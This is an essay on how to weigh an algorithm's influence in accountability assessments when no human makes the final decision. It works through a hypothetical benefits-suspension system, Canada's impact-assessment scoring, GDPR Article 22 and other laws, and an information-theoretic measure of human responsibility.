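# Weighing an algorithm's influence in accountability assessments when no human makes the final decision

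## Accountability and the influence of an algorithm

An accountability assessment examines who must answer for a decision system, for what, to whom and how thoroughly. Public bodies, auditors and researchers assess software that helps decide who receives a benefit or a loan, or how long a convicted person stays in prison. They often ask how much influence the algorithm had, meaning how much its output changed the decision a person then made. This definition presupposes that a person made the decision. But some software can stop a claimant's payments without a person deciding to, and some weapons can select and fire at a target without anyone approving the shot. In such cases, it is much less clear what an assessor learns by measuring the algorithm's influence.

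In a hypothetical case, a contractor builds a model that scores how likely it is that a claimant no longer qualifies for a benefit. A government agency sets the threshold score above which payments stop, and a senior official authorises the system to run without anyone reviewing individual cases. The system decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 8% of them wrong, or 800. The caseworkers who used to do the job got 5% wrong, which would have meant 500 mistakes on the same number of cases. Somebody ought to explain the roughly 300 additional wrong decisions a month.

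### Actor, forum, account and consequences

Research on algorithmic accountability mostly uses a definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation with an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences as a result. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on the records that organisations keep about their AI systems, also adopts this definition.

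The account must justify the actor's conduct to a particular forum, not just release information. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and dismissal to bad publicity. Bovens considered the possibility of consequences essential, but the forum does not have to impose any, since it may well approve of what it hears. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress.

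In the benefit case there are several possible forums. A court would ask whether the suspensions were lawful, an audit office might ask whether the system saved money, and a claimant wants the rent paid. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes. Its mirror image is the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. He described four ways for a forum to deal with it:

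- hold the organisation itself to account;
- hold the person at the top to account for everyone below;
- hold any member to account for the whole;
- judge each individual separately.

Bovens thought the last of these was the most morally adequate, because it judges people by what they contributed rather than by their formal position. It is also the most demanding, since somebody has to work out what each person contributed.

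Publishing the model would not settle any of this. Bovens distinguished transparency from accountability because open records do not guarantee that any particular forum will examine them. *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) made the same distinction for software. It reviewed 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018, 93 of which formed its core, and organized them around Bovens's definition. Wieringa pointed out that seeing how a system works does not explain why anyone wanted it or considered it good enough. If the agency posted its code and threshold online, a claimant could perhaps reconstruct why the payments stopped, but would still not know who had decided that 8% was an acceptable error rate.

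The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, notes that Bovens's definition describes practices in which both sides already agree that the actor owes an explanation. Read literally, it would let an actor escape accountability by denying the obligation. Johnson thinks that is wrong, and suggests that a demand the actor rejects may be the start of a new practice. The contractor in the benefit case could easily deny the obligation by saying that its contract is with the agency and that it owes claimants nothing. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, worry about the same situation. They argue that answerability is merely formal if citizens can demand answers from the administration but not from the developer.

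### Kinds of responsibility

Accountability also differs from responsibility, which has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a drunken sea captain, and *Hart on Responsibility*, a chapter on his scheme, lists four: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. The captain had a duty to keep his passengers safe, his drinking led to the loss of the ship, a court convicted him, and doctors judged him sane enough to answer for his acts. He blamed the winter storms. A storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck, but nobody can call on it to give an explanation, and in this respect a benefits model is more like the storm than the captain.

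In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer use a similar list for people who work with automated systems: role, causal, legal and moral responsibility. The table lists these alongside accountability.

| Relation | What it concerns | In the benefit case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role responsibility | The duties attached to a post, whether or not its holder could affect the outcome | The senior official has a duty to see that eligible people receive their money |
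| Causal responsibility | The contribution that someone or something actually made to the outcome | The model's score, the threshold and the authorisation all contributed to a wrongful suspension |
| Moral responsibility | Whether a person deserves praise or blame, which usually requires control and knowledge | The official may deserve blame for choosing the system while knowing its error rate |
| Legal liability | Whether the law makes someone pay compensation or bear a penalty | The agency might have to repay the claimant even if the contractor made the error |
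| Accountability | Who must explain and justify conduct to a forum | The agency answers to a court, and perhaps the contractor to an auditor |

These relations often apply to the same person, so people may not distinguish them in ordinary speech, but automation separates them. Douer and Meyer give three reasons why an operator's duties may exceed the operator's actual influence. The operator may lack the authority to do what the role requires. The system may be too opaque to control, even with full authority. Or chance may play such a large part that the operator's actions barely change the probability of a bad outcome. A person can then be fully legally responsible for harm to which they contributed very little.

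When no human makes the final decision, there is no caseworker to blame unfairly, and the human contributions are all upstream choices, the decisions people make before the system runs. Those people may have had only general knowledge of the errors. The senior official, for example, can know that about 800 decisions next month will be wrong without being able to name any of the claimants. People disagree about whether that is enough knowledge for blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person meets the conditions of control and knowledge. An agency can still be accountable in such cases, because it can owe an explanation for a result that was nobody's fault.

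### In, on and out of the loop

The standard vocabulary for human involvement comes from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined three positions. With a human in the loop, the robot delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, supervised by an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and delivers force without human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still draws on that report in discussing American military AI.

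Wieringa applies the same terms to civilian software and distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. If the person is in the loop, no action is taken, but if they are on the loop, the action goes ahead. In the benefit case, a caseworker who had to sign each suspension would be in the loop, while one who could cancel suspensions from a list before they took effect would be on it. Currently no caseworker does either, so the humans are out of the loop.

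Sources use these terms differently, so an assessor has to check what each source means by them. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, compared the three terms with those of a US Defense Department directive. The directive's "autonomous weapon system" covers both weapons with a human out of the loop and those with a human supervisor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) replaces the third position with "over the loop", where a person sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The senior official would fit that description if they received monthly error figures. Every case can still be fully automated under such review, which detects harm to individuals late.

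A person's formal role can also differ from what they do in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. If ten caseworkers had to approve the 10,000 monthly decisions, each would have less than ten minutes per case in a month of twenty eight-hour days, even if they did nothing else. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes the same risk for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers judge eligibility for benefits. A public register that lists Avola says the caseworker has the final say. One participant in the project observed that the register could not show the conditions of that work, which might include time pressure and a duty to justify in writing any departure from Avola's recommendation. The researchers developed this scenario with participants, and it is plausible, but it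 is not a measurement of how Avola's caseworkers behave. Human Rights Watch similarly counted a weapon system as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to matter.

Defining full automation case by case avoids some of this trouble. A decision is fully automated if it takes effect without any person judging that case first. A system with a human on the loop therefore produces a fully automated decision whenever the supervisor never looks at the case.

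Loi and Spielkamp reject the idea that full automation deserves special attention. They find the notion unclear, because some human agent always controls the automation and is responsible for it. The case-level definition mostly avoids this objection, since it is compatible with people having chosen the model, the threshold and the rules. They also argue that the distinction does not match what matters ethically. Software that only calculates risk scores for criminal justice may need more scrutiny than software that translates foreign company news for a financial newspaper with no human help. They seem right about the stakes, but the number of people who handled the individual case still affects who is available to answer for it, and this is the part of the problem that full automation makes harder.

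### Where weighing comes in

Wieringa accepts that rigorously assessing every algorithm would be unworkable and too expensive, and so looks for a way to decide how much explanation each system needs. One answer in Wieringa's review comes from Kirsten Martin, a business ethics scholar, who holds that an assessment should weigh the algorithm's role in the decision together with the decision's impact on individuals and society. Wieringa writes that this "might provide some guidance" on how thorough the account must be, but the review gives no scale or formula for it. Martin (2017) goes further in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* and holds designers accountable when they shut other people out of a decision.

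Weighing an algorithm's influence makes sense for systems that assist people. A program that sorts a benefits agency's incoming post has little influence on whether a claimant keeps a benefit. A score that caseworkers read alongside the file has more, and a score they almost always follow has more still. The agency should have to explain more about an algorithm as its influence grows, and if two systems have equal influence, the one with more serious effects should come first.

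The thoroughness of the account can be written as a function *f*(*r*, *i*), where *r* is the algorithm's role, from 0 for none to 1 for total, and *i* is the impact of the decision. In a fully automated decision no person judges the case, so *r* = 1 for every such system and the function becomes *f*(1, *i*), in which only impact varies. The assessment can still rank the benefit system above one that renews library cards. But it cannot use the algorithm's role to distinguish between two benefit systems with the same stakes, even if one agency tested its model on old cases and warned claimants before stopping their money while the other did neither. The role would also stay the same if the contractor cut the error rate from 8% to 2%.

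The loss is worse when the forum wants to know whom to question. When a caseworker made the final decision, a smaller role for the algorithm meant a larger one for the caseworker, whom a court could call in. When *r* is 1, all the influence is attributed to the model. Wieringa remarks that ministers delegate tasks to civil servants, who now delegate them to software, and that this logic would even suggest holding the system itself accountable. But a model cannot meet Bovens's conditions, because it has no conduct to justify and cannot suffer consequences. Human Rights Watch described the same problem with robotic weapons, arguing that the robot could not be punished and that it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable instead.

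However, the algorithm's role is total only in the individual case. People made all the earlier choices, and a weight of 1 does not divide responsibility for those choices among them. If there are 300 extra mistakes a month, the contractor can blame the agency for setting the threshold, the agency can blame the official for approving the system, and the official can blame the contractor for building a poor model.

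## How scoring tools and laws grade the algorithm's role

Several tools grade the algorithm's role in a decision, and several laws set a threshold for that role and attach duties to one side of it. Most of them grade only whether a person takes part in deciding the individual case, which is too narrow for an assessor who wants to know who should answer for the 300 additional mistakes.

### Scales that run up to full automation

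Martin's scale, the simplest, is a continuum from decisions in which technology assists a person to decisions that are fully automated. It has no units, so two assessors could disagree about where to place a score that caseworkers almost always follow. They would agree that the benefit system belongs at the fully automated end.

Systems at that end can still differ in how people deal with mistakes. Martin assumes that every way of deciding produces some mistakes, and thinks a well-governed decision includes a way to identify them, judge whether they are acceptable and correct them. If a factory machine labeled goods and shipped them immediately, nobody could inspect them first. Martin holds that developers whose designs prevent people from checking in this way take on responsibility for the mistakes. A benefits agency that let claimants object before it stopped their payments would therefore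 have a better answer if a court asked how it handled errors.

Martin also counts it as a mistake when a system relies on an inappropriate factor, even if the result is right. If the model suspended an ineligible claimant because of where their father went to university, the 8% error rate would not include that case. Martin's account places too much of the burden on the developer. In the benefit case, the agency may have ordered a system without review and the contractor may have built what the contract described.

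In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König base regulation on risk instead of automation. They argue that technically similar systems can have very different consequences, so requirements should range from minimal or none to very strict, and they use a risk matrix to match the means of control to the use. They assess risk from the position of the person the data describe. A claimant who can't pay the rent is in the same trouble whether a caseworker or a program stopped the payment. A grade based on those consequences therefore need not change much when an agency removes its caseworkers, so it is more useful for deciding how strict to be than for deciding whom to question.

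Krafft and colleagues also distinguish two algorithms inside a system that learns from data. One infers decision rules from past cases, and the other scores a new case by applying those rules. They consider the learning method the core of the system and the scoring step usually rather simple. In the benefit case, the simple scoring step runs 10,000 times a month without a human, but people chose the learning method, the past cases it learned from and the standard for calling a past decision correct.

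*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, reproduces a four-level scale of "action autonomy" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the lowest level, "human support", the system only recommends and a person decides whether to act, as when caseworkers read the score alongside the file. At the next three levels, the human is in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, respectively. The benefit system is at the highest level.

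The compendium also includes the human intervention rate, which measures how often a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct what a system does. A low rate might be a good sign if the supervisor is attentive. In the benefit system, the rate before suspension is zero however many mistakes the model makes, because the agency employs nobody to intervene.

### Applying the OECD levels to real incidents

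In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used the four levels to label 9,001 incidents in which an AI system had directly or indirectly caused harm. The incidents came from three public databases and covered January 2016 to September 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled each incident according to a written codebook, and a smaller model labelled a sample as a check. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred, so they compared the incidents with 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event.

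To assign an autonomy level, the coder identifies the act that caused the harm and then determines who stood between that act and the people it harmed. Under the codebook, an organisation is in the loop only if a person reviews each case. An automatic threshold and an automatic suspension are given as examples of acts with a human out of the loop. The person harmed can't be the human in the loop, so a claimant who notices the missing money and complains does not count as a safeguard.

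These rules would make coding more consistent, but the top level is very broad. It includes any output that reached its recipient without review and harmed them. One incident in the study is a conversation in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The codebook's rule puts this on the same level as an automated benefit suspension, although the two have little else in common. The level also does not identify who was behind the system, which the codebook records with separate labels for the organisation that deployed it, its provider and the supplier of the component that failed.

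The paper analyzes types of harm and what companies disclosed, so it does not report how many of the 1,901 incidents had no human in the loop. It also gives no separate figure for how well the coders agreed on autonomy. The two models agreed closely on the type of risk, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.88 to 0.90. Judging from news reports whether a supervisor could have intervened seems harder, so the autonomy labels may be less reliable.

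Even a full count would not show how common full automation is. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, and 6,771 of the original 9,001 incidents involve no company that files with the SEC. A public benefits agency would appear among the matched incidents only if its contractor filed with the SEC.

One of the study's results does bear on the division of responsibility. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of the incidents involving systems they provided, but in 24% of those involving systems they only deployed. Deployers may know less about how a system can fail, or, as Allmendinger and colleagues suggest, they may have covered the risk under more general warnings. In either case, the difference would not have been visible from the autonomy level.

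### Scoring the benefit system in Canada

Canada's federal government gives automated decision systems a numerical score using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete it and publish the results before a system goes into production. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover partial as well as full automation, including systems that only support an officer who makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the assessment by having an official sign off on each case.

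Answers to the risk questions add points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. A score of up to 25% is Level 1, up to 50% is Level 2, up to 75% is Level 3, and anything above that is Level 4. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off its risk score.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps process benefit claims list a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Mitigation earned no deduction, so the final score was also 30. The system was rated Level 1, which required no peer review or special notice to claimants.

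A reader could easily mistake 30 points for 30%, which would be Level 2. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that people can misinterpret such scores, especially if the documentation is thin.

Some of the risk questions cover whether the system makes the decision or only supports an officer, and whether it takes over decisions that need judgement or discretion. The benefit example doesn't have enough detail to answer all 65 questions, but we can estimate how much a reviewer would change the score. The questions carry different numbers of points, but suppose for simplicity that they all carried the same number. If adding a caseworker who signs each suspension changed two answers from the worst to the best, the score would fall by 2/65 of the maximum, or about 3 percentage points. The table shows the effect for three possible starting scores.

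| Score without a reviewer | Score with a reviewer | Level without | Level with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 37% | 2 | 2 |
| 52% | 49% | 3 | 2 |
| 58% | 55% | 3 | 3 |

On these assumptions, the reviewer changes the level only if the system is already close to a boundary. But the level matters because Canada lets a system decide without direct human involvement at Levels 1 and 2 and requires a human to make the final decision at Levels 3 and 4. An agency could keep its fully automated system at 40% but would have to bring the caseworkers back at 58%.

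In the middle row, the system is at Level 3 without a reviewer and therefore needs one. Adding a reviewer lowers it to Level 2, where the Directive no longer requires one. If the agency then removed the reviewer, the score would go back up to 52%. The agency presumably could not exploit this for long, because departments have to update the assessment when a system's functions change. The example shows that human involvement affects the Canadian score, which in turn determines whether human involvement is required.

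Mitigation can change the score more than the reviewer does. An agency at 58% that earned the 15% deduction would drop to about 49%, a fall of nearly 9 percentage points. That would put it at Level 2, where it could legally run the system with nobody checking individual cases. Whether that is sensible depends on how well the safeguards work. Better data and a way for claimants to appeal, for example, could plausibly prevent more harm than a caseworker who has less than ten minutes per file.

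The Canadian score also reflects how carefully an agency prepared, which improves on a function that counts only the algorithm's role and the decision's impact. Two fully automated benefit systems with the same stakes can therefore receive different scores. Beyond the human decision, the impact level also affects peer review and notice. Government of Canada guidance requires peer review at Levels 2, 3 and 4, with at least one expert at Levels 2 and 3, so the agency in each row of the table would need a review. Depending on the impact level, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Directive also requires departments to notify claimants that a decision will be automated "in whole or in part".

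The score still applies to the system as a whole. A score of 58% does not show how much of it comes from the contractor's model and how much from the agency's decision to use that model for suspensions. The Directive makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for meeting its requirements, so a parliament or court has someone to question. But that responsibility comes with the official's role.

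### Legal thresholds

A legal threshold leaves out most of the detail in a score. It separates systems that cross the line from those that do not, so that an organisation knows whether it has to act. The table compares Canada's rule with three others.

| Rule | Where the line is | What follows on the automated side | Who must comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects | A ban with exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent, subject to safeguards | The data controller |
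| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement | Permission with safeguards, and tighter limits if the decision uses sensitive data | The data controller |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The system reaches impact Level 3 or 4 | A human must make the final decision | The federal department |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | The business |

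Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, automatically stopping a benefit would count as a decision with legal effects. A public agency could hardly claim that the suspension was necessary for a contract, and consent from someone who depends on the payments would be doubtful. So the agency would probably need a law that authorised the system and protected the claimants.

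Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. Krafft and colleagues describe a possible loophole, noticed by several legal scholars, in which a marginal human intervention takes a decision outside the article. The agency could have ten caseworkers click through all 10,000 cases a month. If they approved everything, there would still be 800 mistakes, but the agency could argue that the decisions were no longer solely automated, and it could blame the caseworkers. European data protection authorities reject this reading. Their 2018 guidance requires more than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

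In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave a lender a score about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in protection, because the lender might not have been able to explain a score it did not calculate, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have had to.

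Of these rules, the SCHUFA judgment comes closest to tracing responsibility back to its source, because it allows an assessor to look past the person who signs to the organisation whose output settled the matter. But it is unclear whether the judgment applies to the benefit case. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business and was a controller, meaning it decided why and how it used personal data. The contractor may be processing data only on the agency's instructions, in which case the agency remains the controller and keeps the main duties under Article 22.

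The judgment also leaves assessors with the problem of measuring influence, because the Court did not set a number for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence by itself. Since the benefits model is right in 92% of cases, a perfect caseworker who judged every file independently would agree with it 92% of the time, while a careless one who accepted every output would agree 100% of the time. An assessor who saw only a month of agreement at around 95% could not tell how much the caseworkers had contributed.

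In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The current text starts from a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, while the new text would set out when organisations may make them. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. It would make automation easier to justify, but organisations would still have to determine whether a decision was solely automated.

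The UK's 2025 Act replaced the British version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, so they would probably cover decisions about a disability benefit. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rested on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

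*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) observes that British and international frameworks treat meaningful human involvement as a primary safeguard, while a growing body of research questions whether it works when reviewers lack training, time or information about the context. People often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong. Explanations can make this worse by making reviewers more willing to accept any recommendation, correct or not.

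An agency might respond by sending only the doubtful cases to people. Sargeant and colleagues examine a similar design, in which the system withholds predictions that are too uncertain and a person decides those cases without help. Uncertain predictions tend to be more common for groups under-represented in the data, so members of those groups would more often face slower and less consistent decisions. Their analysis concerns systems that assist people, but the same would presumably happen if the benefits agency automated only the cases with confident predictions. The model's confidence would then determine whether a claimant's decision legally counted as automated or human.

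California's regulations define human involvement in more detail. A person must know how to interpret the system's output, must review it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology counts as having substantially replaced human decision-making. The ten caseworkers who approve everything would fail this test. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but they apply to businesses, so they would not cover the benefits agency.

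In each of the four systems, a decision that counts as automated triggers duties for one organisation. These duties help claimants, who may learn how the system works or have a person review their case. But a court that applied all four rules to the 300 additional mistakes would still not know whether the contractor's model or the agency's threshold had contributed more. The rules also do not settle exactly what counts as the decision, which matters when a process has several stages.

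### A cut-off inside a process that looks human

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a Swedish-style public-sector recruitment case in which a municipality was considering a commercial AI hiring tool. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the supplier for more than ten hours in total, and used the interviews and documents to map how information moved through the hiring process. The municipality had not yet introduced the tool, and the researchers modelled three ways it could do so.

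The tool first removes applicants who fail a mandatory requirement. It then interviews the rest by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. In the most limited version, the municipality would use it only for intake, and recruiters and hiring managers would assess everyone who met the mandatory requirements. In the second version, the tool's ranking would replace the scores that recruiters and managers used to give independently. They would still meet to select candidates, but without having formed their own opinions, and accepting the ranking would take much less effort than overriding it.

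The third version removes the selection meeting and adds a cut-off. Candidates above it go on to a personality test and an interview with people, and a hiring manager chooses among the finalists. The tool rejects everyone else, and no one at the municipality sees their applications.

Suppose 200 people pass the mandatory requirements and the cut-off admits the top 20. The municipality could truthfully report that people interviewed every finalist and a hiring manager made the final choice, even though the other 180 rejections were fully automated. An assessor who graded each case separately would find no human in the loop for 90% of the candidates, but one who gave the whole process a single grade might well choose "human in the loop", because people approve the person who gets the job.

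The number of automated rejections also depends on the cut-off. Admitting 40 candidates instead of 20 would reduce the rejections to 160, even with the same model, scores and errors. Somebody at the municipality or the supplier chooses the cut-off, perhaps based on how many interviews the recruiters have time for. That choice has a large effect on which candidates a human considers, but neither the OECD level nor a yes-or-no legal test records who made it.

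Brännström and colleagues also judged which questions each participant could answer in each version of the process. One was whether the hiring manager could take responsibility for a decision, given how it was reached. The manager could answer this before the tool was introduced. With the cut-off, the manager could not answer it for the rejected candidates, and recruiters could not determine whether those candidates met the criteria or had been treated consistently. These are the researchers' judgements about a model of the process, so they do not show how a real manager would behave. But the conclusion about the rejected candidates seems hard to avoid, since the manager never receives their applications and so cannot judge them.

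Even the most limited version of the tool automatically rejects people who fail a mandatory requirement, which further complicates the line between human and automated decisions. Automatic rejection may be harmless for a doctor without a medical licence, but less so if the program misreads a foreign qualification.

The tool sends a minority of candidates' answers to human evaluators, who score them by hand instead of the tool. The researchers say that no human assessor saw the candidates below the cut-off, but this is slightly too strong, because an evaluator could have scored some of their answers before the tool ranked them. The recruiter's screen doesn't show which candidates had answers scored by hand, so the municipality could not reliably determine which of its 180 rejections were fully automated.

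## Measuring the human share with information theory

Scales and legal thresholds sort reviewers into a few classes, while the ResQu model by Douer and Meyer produces a number from 0 to 1 for a person's share in determining what they and an automated system do together. An assessor could calculate this share from records of what the system recommended and what then happened. The share is zero for a fully automated decision, but it is easy to read too much into that figure.

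### Four stages and a ratio

Douer and Meyer divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. A person, a machine or both can carry out each stage. In the benefit case, the software collects a claimant's records, calculates a score, compares the score with the threshold and stops the payment. The caseworkers who used to do the job carried out at least the analysis and the selection themselves.

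The model describes each stage with variables. For the automation, these are its measurements *Y*₁ to *Yₘ*, its analysis *Yₐ* and the action it selects, *Yₛ*. The human has a matching set, and *Z* is the action that takes effect.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is about a variable before seeing its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that happens once in 100 cases has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses that it won't happen is nearly always right, and an outcome that never varies has an entropy of zero. In general, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible action. The conditional entropy *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains, on average, for someone who already knows *Y*. The human share is

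Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Yₘ*, *Yₐ*, *Yₛ*) / *H*(*Z*)

Douer and Meyer assume that no noise enters between the stages, so any uncertainty about the action that remains once all the automation's variables are known must come from the human. The human share is 0 if those variables completely determine the action and 1 if the action is independent of them.

### A reviewer who reverses decisions at random

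Suppose the benefits agency adds a reviewer, and the model flags 5,000 of the 10,000 monthly cases for suspension. The reviewer reverses a random 10% of the outputs in each direction, so 500 flagged claimants keep their money and 500 unflagged claimants lose it. Half of the cases still end in suspension, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the model's output can predict the final decision 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the human share is about 0.47.

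The table compares this reviewer with three alternatives, assuming the model is wrong in 8% of flagged cases and 8% of unflagged cases.

| Reviewer | Human share | Wrong decisions a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 800 |
| Reverses 1% of outputs at random | 0.08 | 884 |
| Reverses 10% of outputs at random | 0.47 | 1,640 |
| Reverses exactly the outputs that are wrong | 0.40 | 0 |

The random reviewer doubles the number of mistakes but has a larger share than the perfect reviewer, who removes them all. This isn't a flaw if the aim is to measure causal responsibility, since the random reviewer changed 1,000 decisions, but it means that a high share doesn't prove good oversight. A share of 0.47 also doesn't mean that the reviewer decided 47% of the cases, because entropy rises steeply when a rare event becomes slightly less rare.

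The ratio is undefined if the output never varies. If the model suspended everybody and nobody intervened, *H*(*Z*) would be zero and the share would be 0/0. A weapon that fired at everything it detected would produce the same result. No person would be judging individual cases in either example, yet the assessor could not report a human share of zero.

Other researchers measure useful information, so they don't credit random reversals, which add none. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the AI's predictions, and calculates how much better that decision-maker could do after also seeing the human decisions. In an experiment reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible information value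 and unaided human decisions about 15%. Decisions that people made with the AI's help provided only 30%, which means that much of the AI's information was lost when people made the final decision.

The same kind of calculation can measure the AI's contribution instead of the human's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures how much new information an AI adds to what a person already knows. If there is no person, this reduces to the value of the AI's information by itself, which measures how good the system is at the task.

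### The weapon example

Douer and Meyer apply their model to a weapon system that detects objects, classifies them as targets or "noise", and engages the targets. Noise covers anything that resembles a target but should not be attacked, including civilians. An operator sees the classification and always makes the final decision on whether to engage, and can attack an object even if the system classified it as noise.

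In the model, the operator and the automated module are both imperfect detectors. Each observes a value that tends to be higher for targets than for noise, but the two ranges overlap. A detector's sensitivity is the difference between the average values for targets and for noise, measured in standard deviations. The operator and the module observe different, uncorrelated properties, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. In the main numerical example, 20% of the objects are targets, and the operator combines both sources of information optimally.

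The human share then depends mostly on how the two sensitivities compare:

- If the module is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero.
- If the module is less than a third as sensitive, the operator's share is close to 100%.
- If they are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% when both are good and 60% to 80% when both are poor.

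In the last result, the operator's share rises because a poor module gives even a poor operator little reason to change their mind. A manufacturer could therefore increase the human share by making the weapon's sensors worse.

The human share also rises when the operator weighs mistakes differently from the module's designers. When the module was three times as sensitive as the operator and the operator and designers weighed mistakes similarly, the share was under 10%. It rose to between 40% and 50% when the operator's and module's criteria for calling something a target differed more than tenfold. An operator who is much more worried about killing civilians than the designers were has good reason not to follow even a very accurate module.

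Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee the human a major role, which bears on demands for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Their example supports this conclusion only for influence as they define it. The operator's share is low because a rational operator rarely has a reason to veto an attack, but the operator could still veto every one. It seems wrong to say that someone who knowingly approved an attack on good advice had almost no part in it.

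The share can also be the same whether the operator is in the loop or on it, because the information flows in the same way in both cases. But the share doesn't account for how long the operator has to react. If an operator on the loop had two seconds, many attacks would presumably go ahead that the same operator would not have authorised.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human roles by what the person can change. They treat the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a computation can consult. A consultation counts as real only if the answer could lead the machine to more than one output. Being able to stop the machine isn't enough, and they call a setup in which the person can do only that "trivial monitoring".

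The two approaches can disagree. Suppose the benefits reviewer could cancel suspensions but not add any, and cancelled 10% of them. Chiodo and colleagues would presumably call this trivial monitoring, but the ResQu share would be about 0.24, and the reviewer's decisions would matter to the 500 claimants who kept their money each month. Chiodo and colleagues classify setups where humans cannot intervene at all as out of the loop and do not cover them further.

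### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

The weapon calculation describes an ideal operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether real people behave similarly. Students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory where 40% of the items were defective. They judged whether each item was defective from the height of a rectangle on a screen, and a red or green light showed an automated system's classification. They gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

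In the first experiment, with 60 students, Douer and Meyer made the task hard for half of them and easier for the rest by changing how much the heights overlapped. Every student completed 100 trials with a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and 100 with a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice.

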